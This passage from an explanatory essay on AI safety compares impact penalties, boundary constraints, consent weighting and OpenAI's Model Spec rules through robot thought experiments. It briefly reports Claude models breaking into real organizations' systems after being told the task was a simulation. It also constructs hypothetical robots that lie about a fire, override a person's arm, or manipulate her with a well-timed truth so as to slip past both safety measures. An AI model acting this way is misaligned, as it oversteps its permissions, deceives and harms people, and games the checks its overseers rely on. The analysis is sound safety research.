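where γ is the discount factor. That margin can't be larger than α₄, and α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, so their sum is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore implies α₄ > 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. A reward two steps away would then count for about 1% of an immediate one. The SafeLife agents had a discount factor of 0.97.

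Nayebi states that measures of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents that use tools for hours, however, would need richer training data.

### Letting consent set the penalty

A designer could also use boundaries to decide what the impact measure counts. Suppose the vase belongs to Ben, and the robot multiplies the penalty for breaking it by a weight that Ben chooses. With a weight of 1, the route through the vase scores 0.5. If Ben was planning to throw the vase away, he might set the weight to 0. The route would then score 1, and the robot would take it. At weights above 0.4, the robot takes a different route.

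Consent could change the baseline instead. If Ben asks the robot to throw out the vase, the baseline becomes a world without the vase, so the robot receives no penalty for throwing it out. Either version fixes a fault in ordinary impact measures, which penalize the loss of the vase no matter who has agreed to it.

Weighting the relative reachability score can't replace the boundary constraint, because the score for overriding Ana is 0 at any weight. The constraint would also need an exception for consent, or the robot couldn't help with Ana's physiotherapy. The designer has to specify whose consent counts for what, since Ben may give up his vase but not Ana's control of her arm.

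### What developers already write down

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, combines similar ideas in plain language. The October 2025 version lists both "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

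The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the spec is organized around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The firm boundaries resemble constraints, while the model has to weigh foreseeable consequences as it would a penalty. But these boundaries limit the model's conduct and are not Markov blankets around people. The value closest to Critch's concern is human agency, which covers people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

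The Spec also ranks its rules. Nobody can override a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the October revision moved "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level to the user level. He regretted the change, although the AI model Opus judged that it made no practical difference. The user's consent can now lift this rule, much as Ben's consent removes the penalty for breaking his vase. But side effects often affect people other than the user, so other rules have to protect those people.

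A new root-level rule in the revised Spec requires the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless it has explicit instructions to do otherwise. The rule applies even if somebody describes the task as a simulation. The Claude models that broke into real organizations' systems had been told their task was a simulation, so the rule addresses the same failure. Mowshowitz objects that it should cover all of an action's effects, not only side effects. The revised Spec also forbids the model to get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, which addresses the problem of the unrestricted helper in plain language.

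Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. Relying on character leaves the model more room to judge when to be cautious. But written rules need judgement too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to show what the model should do in difficult cases.

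### When the rules disagree

Suppose Ben has collapsed behind a locked door, and Ana has the key but refuses to hand it over. A robot can reach Ben by breaking the door, which it can't repair, or by twisting the key out of Ana's hand, opening the door and giving the key back. An agent with only an impact penalty would take the key, because it could undo everything it had done. An agent with only a boundary rule that protects people's bodies would break the door.

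With both a boundary constraint and an impact penalty, the robot breaks the door if the reward for the rescue is larger than the penalty. But if the boundary constraint also protects property and the door's owner hasn't agreed, the robot isn't allowed to break it, and Ben gets no help. Most people would break the door because a life matters more than a door, but neither rule includes that comparison.

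The reward might not make the robot save Ben either. A robot whose task is to deliver parcels gets no reward for saving him, so even a tiny penalty for breaking the door would make it drive past. With an inaction baseline, his death adds no penalty, since he would also have died if the robot had done nothing.

The designer could add an exception for emergencies. Somebody would then have to define an emergency, and a robot that mistakenly believed it had found one could break into a house for no reason. A rule requiring the robot to minimize boundary violations by anyone, not just its own, wouldn't clearly help, because nobody has attacked Ben.

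### When no action passes

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the detour in the first example. A robot with a boundary constraint and an impact penalty breaks the vase, because doing so scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0. If the designer had also made impact a constraint, with a limit of 0.1, neither remaining route would be allowed and the robot would stay where it was. Standing still is safe for a parcel robot but not for a car on a winding road.

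The veto in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* has a fallback for such cases. If no action reaches the required grade, the agent must choose one with the highest grade. The paper proves that an agent that always minimizes the harm it can guarantee never makes its position worse, so it can't deliberately get into a situation where no action reaches the required grade and then use the fallback to justify what it does next. This result holds only if the agent has a correct model of what each action can lead to.

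The fallback also needs a single scale for every kind of harm. In the water world, poisoning somebody has a grade of 0 and missing a deadline has a grade of 0.2. For the robot, the designer would have to grade breaking a vase against overriding Ana. The designer needs this scale whenever every option breaks a rule, even though using a constraint seemed to make it unnecessary.

The robot could instead stop and ask. To ask less often, it might learn to predict people's answers from their earlier ones, and act alone whenever it was confident enough in its prediction. But confidence is hard to interpret when several options are acceptable. If a person would be equally happy with either of two routes, a good predictor might give each a 50% chance of being chosen. With ten such routes, it would give each 10%, although the robot could safely take any of them.

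Confidently predicting what a user will choose also doesn't give an agent permission to act on that prediction. The current Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets the model point out that a user may regret sending an angry email. But the model must not act on its guess about the user's final choice as though the user had made that choice.

### Harms that pass both

The robot with both rules took the detour because each of the other two routes did harm that one of the rules could measure. Suppose a fourth route, with a task reward of 0.9, runs through the place where Ana is standing. The robot falsely tells her that the building is on fire, and she leaves, then returns when she discovers that it isn't. The relative reachability penalty is 0 because Ana can come back. Infiltration is also 0 because the lie reaches her through her ears and she decides to leave. With no penalties, the route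 scores 0.9, which is higher than the detour's score.

The override can also pass both tests, because infiltration falls to 0 if the robot always raises Ana's arm instead of tossing a coin to decide. The robot then takes that route for 0.95.

Nayebi's truthfulness score would rule out the lie about the fire, and OpenAI's Spec has honesty as a separate value. Neither an impact penalty nor an infiltration limit protects against lying. But an honest robot could still get Ana to move by choosing when to tell her something true. It could wait until she was in its way and then tell her that her sister had called an hour ago in tears.
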